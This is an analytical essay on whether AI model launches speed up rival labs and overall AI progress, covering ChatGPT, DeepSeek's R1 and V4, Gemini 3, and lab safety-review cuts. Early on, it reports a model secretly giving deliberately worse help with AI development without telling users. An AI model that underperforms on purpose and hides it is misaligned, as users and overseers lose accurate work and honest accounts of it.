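It is uncertain how much a released model would help another lab's research. The best evidence comes from inside the companies that make such models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

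A rival would gain less than that from a launch, because it would otherwise be using its own model or an older one and would gain only the difference between that and the new model. OpenAI, for instance, makes its own coding tool, Codex. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year before. A university group with no frontier model of its own could gain more, but may not have enough computing power to test its ideas. Writing code is also only part of the work. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing most of its code, human review became a bottleneck.

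Limits on what a model will do for people building AI reduce the help that rivals get from its launch, but they also protect the lab's own business. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse help with AI development, including the design of training systems, without telling users. After developers complained, Anthropic changed the model to refuse openly or pass the request to a weaker one. The newsletter objected even to the revised version, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software on Windows.

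If using a newly launched model substantially speeds up research at other labs, the number of experiments per researcher at those labs should rise soon after the launch, with the largest increases at the labs that use the model most.

### Governments

Officials may take a launch as a sign that their country is ahead or falling behind. If they respond with money, chips or faster permits for power plants, they would speed up their own country's labs. Sanctions and export controls would instead slow down labs in other countries.

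The American response in April 2026 was mostly an attempt to slow others down. On 22 April, a House committee advanced a bill to let the government sanction those who extract capabilities from American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In a memo signed the next day, Kratsios promised to help labs defend themselves against "industrial-scale" distillation by entities based mainly in China. The Associated Press, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026), reported that the memo came as China was narrowing the gap in the AI race. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

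So governments see competition between labs as competition between countries. But the memo and the bill were reactions to copying, and neither directed American labs to develop AI faster. The evidence for this channel would be stronger if officials cited a rival's model to justify a new budget or a loosened rule.

Attempts to slow a rival country can also push its labs towards other methods. A November Reuters report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), warned that Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could make American limits on chip sales less effective. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the US government and American labs cracking down on distillation and chip sales at the same time later that month.

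### When a launch slows rivals down

A launch can also discourage competitors if it shows that they are far behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would have to spend $2 billion to build a competitive model and would earn $10 billion if it succeeded. The project is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 20%. If a competitor that is slightly ahead launches a model, the lab might raise its estimate of that chance from 15% to 40%, because it now knows such a model can be built. If the competitor turned out to be two years ahead, the lab might lower its estimate to 5%.

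A discouraged lab can buy access to the leader's model instead of training its own, or build something cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese labs might aim for low prices rather than the highest capability, and that different labs may be pursuing different goals. That wouldn't necessarily ease the pressure on the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A company losing that business to cheaper competitors might hurry to build something they can't match.

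The leader might instead decide that research is no longer worth the money. If others can copy each new model within months, the leader has less time to earn back what it spent. Epoch AI mentions this possibility, which economists associate with Kenneth Arrow, but doubts that copying is easy enough to have that effect. As long as a competitor has to run most of its own experiments, it can't wait for the leader to do the work.

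## What have rivals done after major launches?

Rivals have often treated a major launch as an emergency, but it is harder to tell what they then did differently. Outsiders can usually see launch dates and sometimes a leaked memo, but companies rarely disclose changes to their safety reviews or research spending.

The table sets out what companies and reporters have made public about the responses to five launches.

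| Launch | What rivals said | Release dates | Safety review | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | Little | No rush to launch chatbots | No reported change | Other labs trained models as large or larger |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Google declared a "code red" | Google's Bard may have come out a few months early | Google sped up its reviews | Google moved staff to AI products; Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI |
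| DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | OpenAI promised to bring releases forward | Possibly no change | No reported change | No clear change |
| Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025) | OpenAI declared a "code red" | GPT-5.2 may have come out up to three weeks early | No reported change | OpenAI moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Little | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change |

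### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", or emergency. *The new chatbot is a 'code red' for Google's search business*, a New York Times story syndicated in Jordan News, cited a leaked memo and an audio recording in reporting that Google had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference in May. Trust and Safety staff normally deal with abuse and harmful content, so moving them could have weakened safety work. Google's managers had good reason to worry, because advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advert.

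In January 2023, *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023) reported that Google's founders had become involved again and that the company had more than 20 AI projects under way. A company presentation seen by the New York Times described a "green lane" to speed AI products through ethical review. Google also planned to let teams developing AI do some of their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

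Later accounts suggest that reviews became less careful, which a plan for faster review doesn't prove by itself. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today, relied on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told senior research and safety staff to fast-track AI projects, according to a recording of Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group and attended the meeting. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, Google's chatbot. Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to launch an experiment, and that the edits had added risks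 to the document.

Bloomberg reporters heard similar complaints from 18 current and former Google workers. Their story, which Insurance Journal carried as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), quotes one employee who tested Bard before the launch and called it "a pathological liar". Another found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have caused a crash. According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg also reported that managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Google responded that it was still investing in its ethics teams.

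The recording, the documents and two separate sets of interviews make this the best evidence that a launch can lead a rival to take less care. But the reviewers were mostly worried about false or harmful answers, not a catastrophe, and Google opened Bard to only some users at first.

It is less certain how much earlier Bard came out because of ChatGPT. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft had planned to unveil a chatbot in its Bing search engine, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. The timing suggests that Google was reacting to Microsoft as well as to OpenAI. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "in a different world" the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down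 the line". Pichai was recalling events from almost three years earlier, and he had a reason to say that Google had not been far behind.

Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, gave a different account in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said Google had already planned to release LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, publicly at the end of 2022. If so, Google missed that date, and ChatGPT may not have brought Bard forward at all. Lemoine is not an ideal source, since he had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, but ChatGPT could plausibly have sped up Bard's release by anything from no time to a few months.

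Google made a more lasting change later in 2023, when it merged DeepMind and Google Brain under Demis Hassabis. By December, the company's new Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of tests, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The merger is better evidence of faster development than Bard, which ran on an existing model, although Google might eventually have combined the labs without ChatGPT.

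Microsoft began much of its AI push before ChatGPT came out. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Fortune (2023). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, a month before ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. It laid off the rest in March 2023. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) presented those layoffs as part of the AI race. The October reassignments came too early to be a response to ChatGPT's success, though Microsoft's own plans for AI may have contributed to them.

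Some of the pressure at Microsoft did come after the launch. In a March email seen by the New York Times, Sam Schillace, a technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. Schillace argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Microsoft also invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January, according to Fortune's coverage of Bard (2023). This is the clearest case of a large investment in AI development soon after a launch, but it came from OpenAI's partner, not a rival.

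The evidence from Meta is weaker. One employee told the Washington Post that colleagues had shared memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. The memos show what some staff wanted, but not that Meta changed its process. Joelle Pineau, one of Meta's research leaders, said the company kept its reviews efficient but that "the priority is to make the right decisions".

### Why GPT-3 caused less alarm

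OpenAI had demonstrated much of the underlying technology two and a half years earlier. In June 2020, it gave selected developers access through a programming interface to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 impressed researchers, but it didn't lead Google to rush out a chatbot. Google had announced its own chatbot, Meena, that year and decided it was too risky to release.

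Rivals responded to GPT-3 with research. During 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a model of about the same size, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model three times the size. These labs might have built such models anyway, since researchers already knew that larger models usually performed better. Still, a launch that causes no public alarm can influence what other labs build, and a lab that wants to avoid speeding up rivals can't assume that restricting access to a programming interface with a waiting list will be enough.

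Access is the most obvious difference between the two launches. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page, and by April 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. But easy access can't be the whole explanation, because Meta released a similar chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". It would change the subject if a user asked about religion, for example, while ChatGPT would write a prayer on request.

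Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Post that Google and Meta might have had models as good as the one behind ChatGPT, but that OpenAI had spent two years collecting feedback from people who used its models. GPT-3's quiet release therefore helped OpenAI make the product that later alarmed Google.

Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, thought Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT gave it one by threatening search, which is probably the most important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. A developer with access to GPT-3 could build a writing tool, which did Google little harm, but someone who asked ChatGPT a question might not use Google at all.

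### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 and an earlier model, V3, with a fraction of the computing power that American labs used. Investors sold technology shares around the world because they doubted that huge spending on AI infrastructure made sense, according to a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld. Index.vn, a small news site, says Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion and repeats a report that Meta set up a "war room" to study the model.

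On 28 January Altman praised R1 on social media and added, "we will pull up some releases" (quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*). This looks like a plain admission that a rival's launch had changed OpenAI's schedule. Three days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the release forward because of R1.

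OpenAI's earlier statements make it doubtful that R1 moved the o3-mini launch by more than a few days. OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman wrote that it would arrive in about "a couple of weeks", according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* OpenAI released it on 31 January, two weeks after that post. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that the company also said it had kept to its original schedule.

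R1 probably didn't shorten the outside safety testing of o3-mini either. In the same post of 17 January, Altman thanked external safety researchers for testing the model and said OpenAI had finalised a version of it. OpenAI could still have cut some later internal check, but nobody has reported that it did.

R1 may have had more influence on how OpenAI shared its models. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that Altman expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years and thought it had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. By April OpenAI was planning an open model. An industry analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the plan was not mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, because customers already wanted models they could run on their own machines.

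R1's release could have raised or lowered research spending. If good models were cheap to train, labs might need fewer chips, which is why Nvidia's shares fell. But a lab could also use the same methods with more chips to build something better. The largest American spending plans don't show which effect R1 had, because they came too early for it to have caused them. Microsoft announced on 3 January, before R1's release, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, the day after the release.

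### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google's release of Gemini 3 clearly alarmed OpenAI's leaders. On 1 December 2025, thirteen days after the release, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman reports that in a memo he told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and promised a new reasoning model the following week that had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. Reporters at The Information and the Wall Street Journal saw the memo, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*, and an OpenAI executive later discussed the code red openly.

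GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. By the dates in 9to5Mac, GPT-5.1 had come out 97 days after GPT-5. According to a Verge report summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward under pressure from competitors. If that is right, customers got the model less than three weeks earlier than planned.

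Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red. This is compatible with The Verge's report, which concerned only the launch date.

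Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. No outside evidence shows whether the protocols or the time allowed for them changed. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says that some employees had reportedly asked for a delay so they could improve the model, though the improvements may have had nothing to do with safety. The memo also included a request for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions, which could mean refusing fewer risky requests or simply being more useful.

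OpenAI gave ChatGPT more staff and computing power and postponed advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, work on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Kahn and colleagues report that the company planned to keep this up for eight weeks and end with another release in late January. Having people work on a chatbot's speed and personalisation may do little for frontier research, and delaying agents could even have slowed part of it. But the code red also covered the models behind ChatGPT, so some of the extra effort probably went into making them more capable.

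Keegan, in *Altman*, quotes Altman as later saying that Gemini 3 "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared". Companies respond to the effect they expect a launch to have on their business, so they can respond just as strongly when that expectation is wrong.

### Shorter safety testing

The most direct evidence of shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for o3, a much more capable reasoning model. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

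One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers also told the newspaper that the company no longer tested models rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. This fell far short of Altman's 2023 promise to accept less risk as models became more powerful.

The people in this case complained that the tests themselves had become less thorough, which faster methods wouldn't explain. Less time alone doesn't always mean worse testing, because a lab can reuse earlier tests or automate them, and GPT-4's six months may have been unusually long.

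The report is still better evidence about the effects of competition than about the effects of particular launches. Nobody quoted in it blamed a specific rival's release for the cuts, and OpenAI may have shortened testing gradually as more companies entered the market. Linking the cuts to R1, for example, would require evidence that OpenAI planned a longer testing period for o3 before R1's release in January 2025 than it did afterward. Google's treatment of Bard is better evidence about launches, because Walker's instruction to fast-track projects directly followed ChatGPT's release.

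### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that it was very cheap and ran on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Investors hardly reacted, and stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan reached new highs the following Monday.

V4 was much better than DeepSeek's earlier models but did not clearly beat the other leading open-weight models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, V4 trailed American competitors on tests. Investors also expected cheap Chinese models by then. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that the announcement had "followed a rather predictable path".

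This comparison with R1 is helpful because both models were cheap and came from the same company. The main difference was that R1 came as a surprise. However, the evidence is about share prices, and engineers at other labs could have studied V4 closely while investors ignored it. Governments may also have cared more than investors did, since a strong model that runs on Huawei's chips makes American export controls less effective.

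### What the cases have in common

A launch alarms rivals most when it surprises them and threatens the business they depend on. ChatGPT did both to Google, and Gemini 3 did both to OpenAI, but V4 did neither. Surprise and threat matter more than how capable the model is, which is why BlenderBot and ChatGPT had such different effects despite launching within three months of each other.

Rivals usually respond to a launch first with a model they already have. Google used LaMDA for Bard, and OpenAI had o3-mini and GPT-5.2 ready or nearly ready, as it probably did with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Release dates therefore shift only slightly, by at most a few months for Bard and a few weeks for GPT-5.2. Any change in the speed of research would show up in later models, and by then many other events could also explain it.

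Companies' statements are a poor guide to how much a rival's launch changed their plans. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI publicly promised to bring releases forward, then said that o3-mini had come out on schedule. A company has reasons to appear fast to customers and investors but unhurried to people who worry about safety. Leaked documents and recordings are more reliable, and they are a large part of why the evidence that Google sped up in 2023 is stronger than the evidence in any other case.

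Even leaks give a one-sided picture, because journalists write about emergencies but seldom about meetings where managers decide to change nothing. OpenAI had also declared code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, according to Kahn and colleagues, which suggests that the phrase had become a fairly ordinary way to set priorities. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how often launches change what rivals do. It may also omit the most important changes, since a lab that drops a safety test or doubles the computing power for its next model has little reason to tell anyone.

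## Did these launches make AI progress faster than it would have been?

Launches probably made AI progress somewhat faster, but nobody has measured by how much. A rival's response doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. Google, for example, could release Bard early without finishing its next generation of models any sooner. People estimate a launch's effect by extending earlier trends or asking what rivals would have done without it.

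ChatGPT is the best launch to test because rivals responded to it more strongly than to any other, and we have four years of data since. If it greatly sped up AI, some measure of progress should have started rising faster after November 2022.

### Which trends changed after ChatGPT

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Bend soon after ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train frontier models | 5× a year since 2020 | The same | No |
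| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | No comparable figure | 6× in 2023, then 2.5× a year | Possibly |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | Up 28% a year, 2020 to 2022 | Down 3% in 2023, then up 56% and 73% | No, it came in 2024 |
| Private investment in generative AI | No comparable figure | Sharp rise in 2023 | Probably |
| Time between record-setting models | No comparable scores | 11.5 months after GPT-4, about 7 weeks in 2025 | No |
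| Epoch AI's capability index | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | No, it came in 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year from 2022 | Fell 0.156 a year from February 2026 | No, it came in 2026 |

Training compute has grown steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. This steadiness is evidence against the launches having had a large effect, but it doesn't prove they had none. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, so sustaining the growth for four years means paying about 150 times as much for a training run. Without ChatGPT, investors might have refused to pay, and growth might have slowed.

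The largest cloud companies' capital spending did rise above its pre-ChatGPT trend, but not until 2025. John Dinsdale, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, said that data-centre spending and new capacity had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the companies' spending at $97 billion in 2020 and $159 billion in 2022. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about $204 billion in 2023, but it was $154 billion. In 2024 it was $241 billion, still below the trend figure of $261 billion. In 2025 it was $416 billion, compared with a trend figure of $334 billion.

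The old trend may be too high a baseline, because the pandemic increased demand for cloud computing. Some delay is also to be expected, since a very large data centre takes about two years to build, but a longer delay leaves more room for other causes. By 2025 the labs had reasoning models and large revenues, and either could have persuaded companies to build. The growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected capital spending of $770 billion by five companies in 2026, and Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, reported more than $130 billion from four of them in one quarter.

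Chip sales responded sooner. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI connects the 2023 surge with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's new H100 chip, without trying to separate their effects. Private investors moved quickly too. NISO's *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024) lists soaring investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, among the main findings of an annual survey of the field. Some of that money may have been diverted from other kinds of AI, in which case total AI investment rose by less.

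None of this produced better frontier models quickly. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and no model beat it on Epoch AI's capability index until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so eleven and a half months later, by a margin well within the error. The pace then picked up, and in 2025 labs set seven new records. The gap between OpenAI's whole-number releases shortened only slightly, from 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither count is a good measure of progress by itself, because companies choose their version numbers and more frequent releases can mean smaller steps.

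AI capability scores began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April, about seventeen months after ChatGPT, and finds that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on later data, estimates that it has been doubling every three and a half months in recent models, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate.

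Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four sets of scores and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of models released up to six months later. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly measure maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and labs have trained their models hardest.

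ChatGPT could still have contributed, if the money it attracted paid for the research behind reasoning models. But the timing of each company's progress makes it harder to believe that launches simply spurred rivals to move faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration occurred at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, more than a year after OpenAI had shown that reasoning worked. If Anthropic did reproduce the technique within two weeks, as rumour has it, the technique took much longer to speed up the company's progress.

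OpenAI's pretraining loss measures how badly its models predict unseen text after the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record back to GPT-3.5, while acknowledging that it would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell steadily until February 2026 and about seven times faster after that. So OpenAI's progress on this measure did not speed up in the three years after it launched ChatGPT. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure doesn't cover the second stage of training, which explains why it doesn't reflect the arrival of reasoning models.

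The 2026 changes have more direct explanations than a rival's launch. The commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of two years' research at once. METR judged that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from AI helping with the research, according to a summary by Globaia. Anthropic's staff get that help whether or not the company releases the model.

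A more basic problem is that these trends are too imprecise to show whether ChatGPT brought everything forward by two months or had no effect. A two-month shift would make training compute on any given day about 30% higher than otherwise, a difference easily lost among rough estimates of what each model used. It would raise the capability index by little more than one point, while the 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's score is about nine points wide. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, which leaves almost no baseline. The trends do make it unlikely that ChatGPT transformed the pace of research within a year.

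### What was already under way

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success did not cause the jump in capability that the public saw in March 2023. If OpenAI had withheld ChatGPT but still released GPT-4 that March, GPT-4 would have shown investors and rivals how good language models had become, about three and a half months later than ChatGPT did. Anthropic also had a chatbot ready that it had not released.

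The method for improving models was also public. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI had published scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Any lab with enough money could use them to estimate how much better a larger model would perform.

But few companies had been willing to spend that money. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that after GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did this only after ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without a clear idea of what the product would be, and that investors there began funding very large models after ChatGPT showed them what it could be. If Hao is right, knowing the method was not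 enough to make these companies and investors spend the money, and a popular product helped persuade them. GPT-4 might have persuaded them a few months later, though it might have attracted less attention without a free chatbot to introduce it.

Apart from the launches, falling chip prices help to explain the boom of 2025, but they don't explain the rush to buy chips in 2023. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, but Epoch AI found that it hardly changed until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Still, companies would have bought many H100s even without the launches, since Nvidia had announced the chip months before ChatGPT came out.

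### Published estimates of the time gained

A few people have estimated the size of the acceleration. Their figures are judgements, not measurements, and they cover different causes: a company's existence, a line of research, or a single launch.

In 2023, a commenter on an online forum made the largest of the detailed guesses, that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. The commenter reasoned that very few companies were near the frontier, that OpenAI could have waited longer to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 without Anthropic, and that each new feature from one company pressed the other to respond. Anthropic had released nothing to the public when ChatGPT came out, so if the commenter is right about that launch, a competitor can speed up the field just by existing.

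The author whose post had prompted the comment disagreed, saying it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product earlier brings transformative AI forward by the same amount. The author argued that research would have continued if ChatGPT had been delayed, and that the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months. If investors fund AI for as long as it is fashionable, an earlier ChatGPT means earlier funding, but if they respond to how good the best visible model is, GPT-4 would have brought in much the same money on its own. The author guessed that the truth was somewhere in between, and added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed lawmakers' attention.

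The commenter thought the launches could speed up AI progress by more months than the products came early, because money and talent that arrive sooner attract more of both. The author replied that if all these things were going to happen anyway, moving them forward by three months should move the end point forward by only about three months. That seems right unless the early start changes something lasting, such as how many companies are in the race.

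A second debate concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends having helped develop the technique. Christiano's "wild" guess is that this work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. Christiano thinks other methods worked nearly as well and companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. Christiano also argues that delay has a downside, because the longer people underestimate AI, the faster they will rush in when they realize what it can do.

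One reader objected that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't realised how good language models already were, and that they would have found out when GPT-4 arrived, if not before. In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the two then worked towards an estimate for the launch itself:

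- The reader put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%.
- Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, Christiano put the cost of launching ChatGPT at one to four weeks.
- The reader thought this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go into frontier research. Adding a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, the reader arrived at eight to sixteen weeks.

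Christiano also objected that the events people call decisive can't all be, because their effects would add up to far more than the whole variation in AI investment. He later conceded that this was too quick, because independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent events that each raise or lower investment by $10 billion would typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. So an estimate that ChatGPT changed investment by $10 billion is not absurd, even if many other events mattered as much.

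The estimate of total investment, $200 billion to $500 billion, is probably the weakest number in the exchange. Vanguard puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2023, for AI and everything else, at $154 billion. That leaves out start-ups and researchers' salaries, but it makes the estimate look high. If the true total was $100 billion, the same $10 billion would be a 10% increase, and Christiano's rule of thumb would give an acceleration of about a month. Christiano and the reader also had a stake in the answer, since Christiano had worked on RLHF and the reader had spent two years arguing that it was harmful. Both wrote before the spending boom and could not know how much money would follow.

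### "Someone else would have released it"

A lab that critics blame for a launch can reply that a rival would soon have released something similar, which at the extreme means the launch made no difference. One reader told Christiano that his work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most scientific work has no other kind of effect. The objection therefore reduces the effect of a launch without eliminating it, but the size of the reduction is an open question.

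Suppose, using invented numbers, that if a lab had held back its model, there was an 80% chance that a rival would have launched an equivalent one after 4 months and a 20% chance that it would have done so after 18. The average wait would have been 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 18 = 6.8 months. The lab's launch made such a model available at most 6.8 months earlier on average, because the lab might have changed its mind and launched before its rival did.

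An equivalent product arriving 6.8 months early doesn't make the next generation of models 6.8 months early, since research goes on in the meantime. If 30% of the time gained passes through to development, the launch speeds up AI by 0.3 × 6.8, or about two months. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Launch comes early by | AI development speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
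| None | 6.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 95% chance of a quick rival | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% chance of a quick rival | 11.0 months | 3.3 months |
| Quick rival takes 2 months | 5.2 months | 1.6 months |
| Slow rival takes 36 months | 10.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 10% passes through | 6.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 60% passes through | 6.8 months | 4.1 months |

More than half of the 6.8 months comes from the one-in-five chance that no rival is ready. A lab that ignores this chance will underestimate its effect, even if it is right that someone else would probably have launched soon.

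The share that passes through matters most, and people know the least about it. The forum commenter and the post's author were really arguing about this share. On the commenter's view, it could be above 100%, which would make the effect in this example longer than 6.8 months, while the author thought it was well below 100%.

Past launches offer some guidance on the rival's delay. Other labs needed eleven and a half months to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, in about four. These lags probably understate how long the world would have waited without the launches, because the launches themselves gave rivals information. DeepSeek knew from September 2024 that reasoning models worked. If OpenAI had kept quiet, DeepSeek might have needed longer, and using the observed four months in the calculation would then underestimate how much the launch sped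 up progress.

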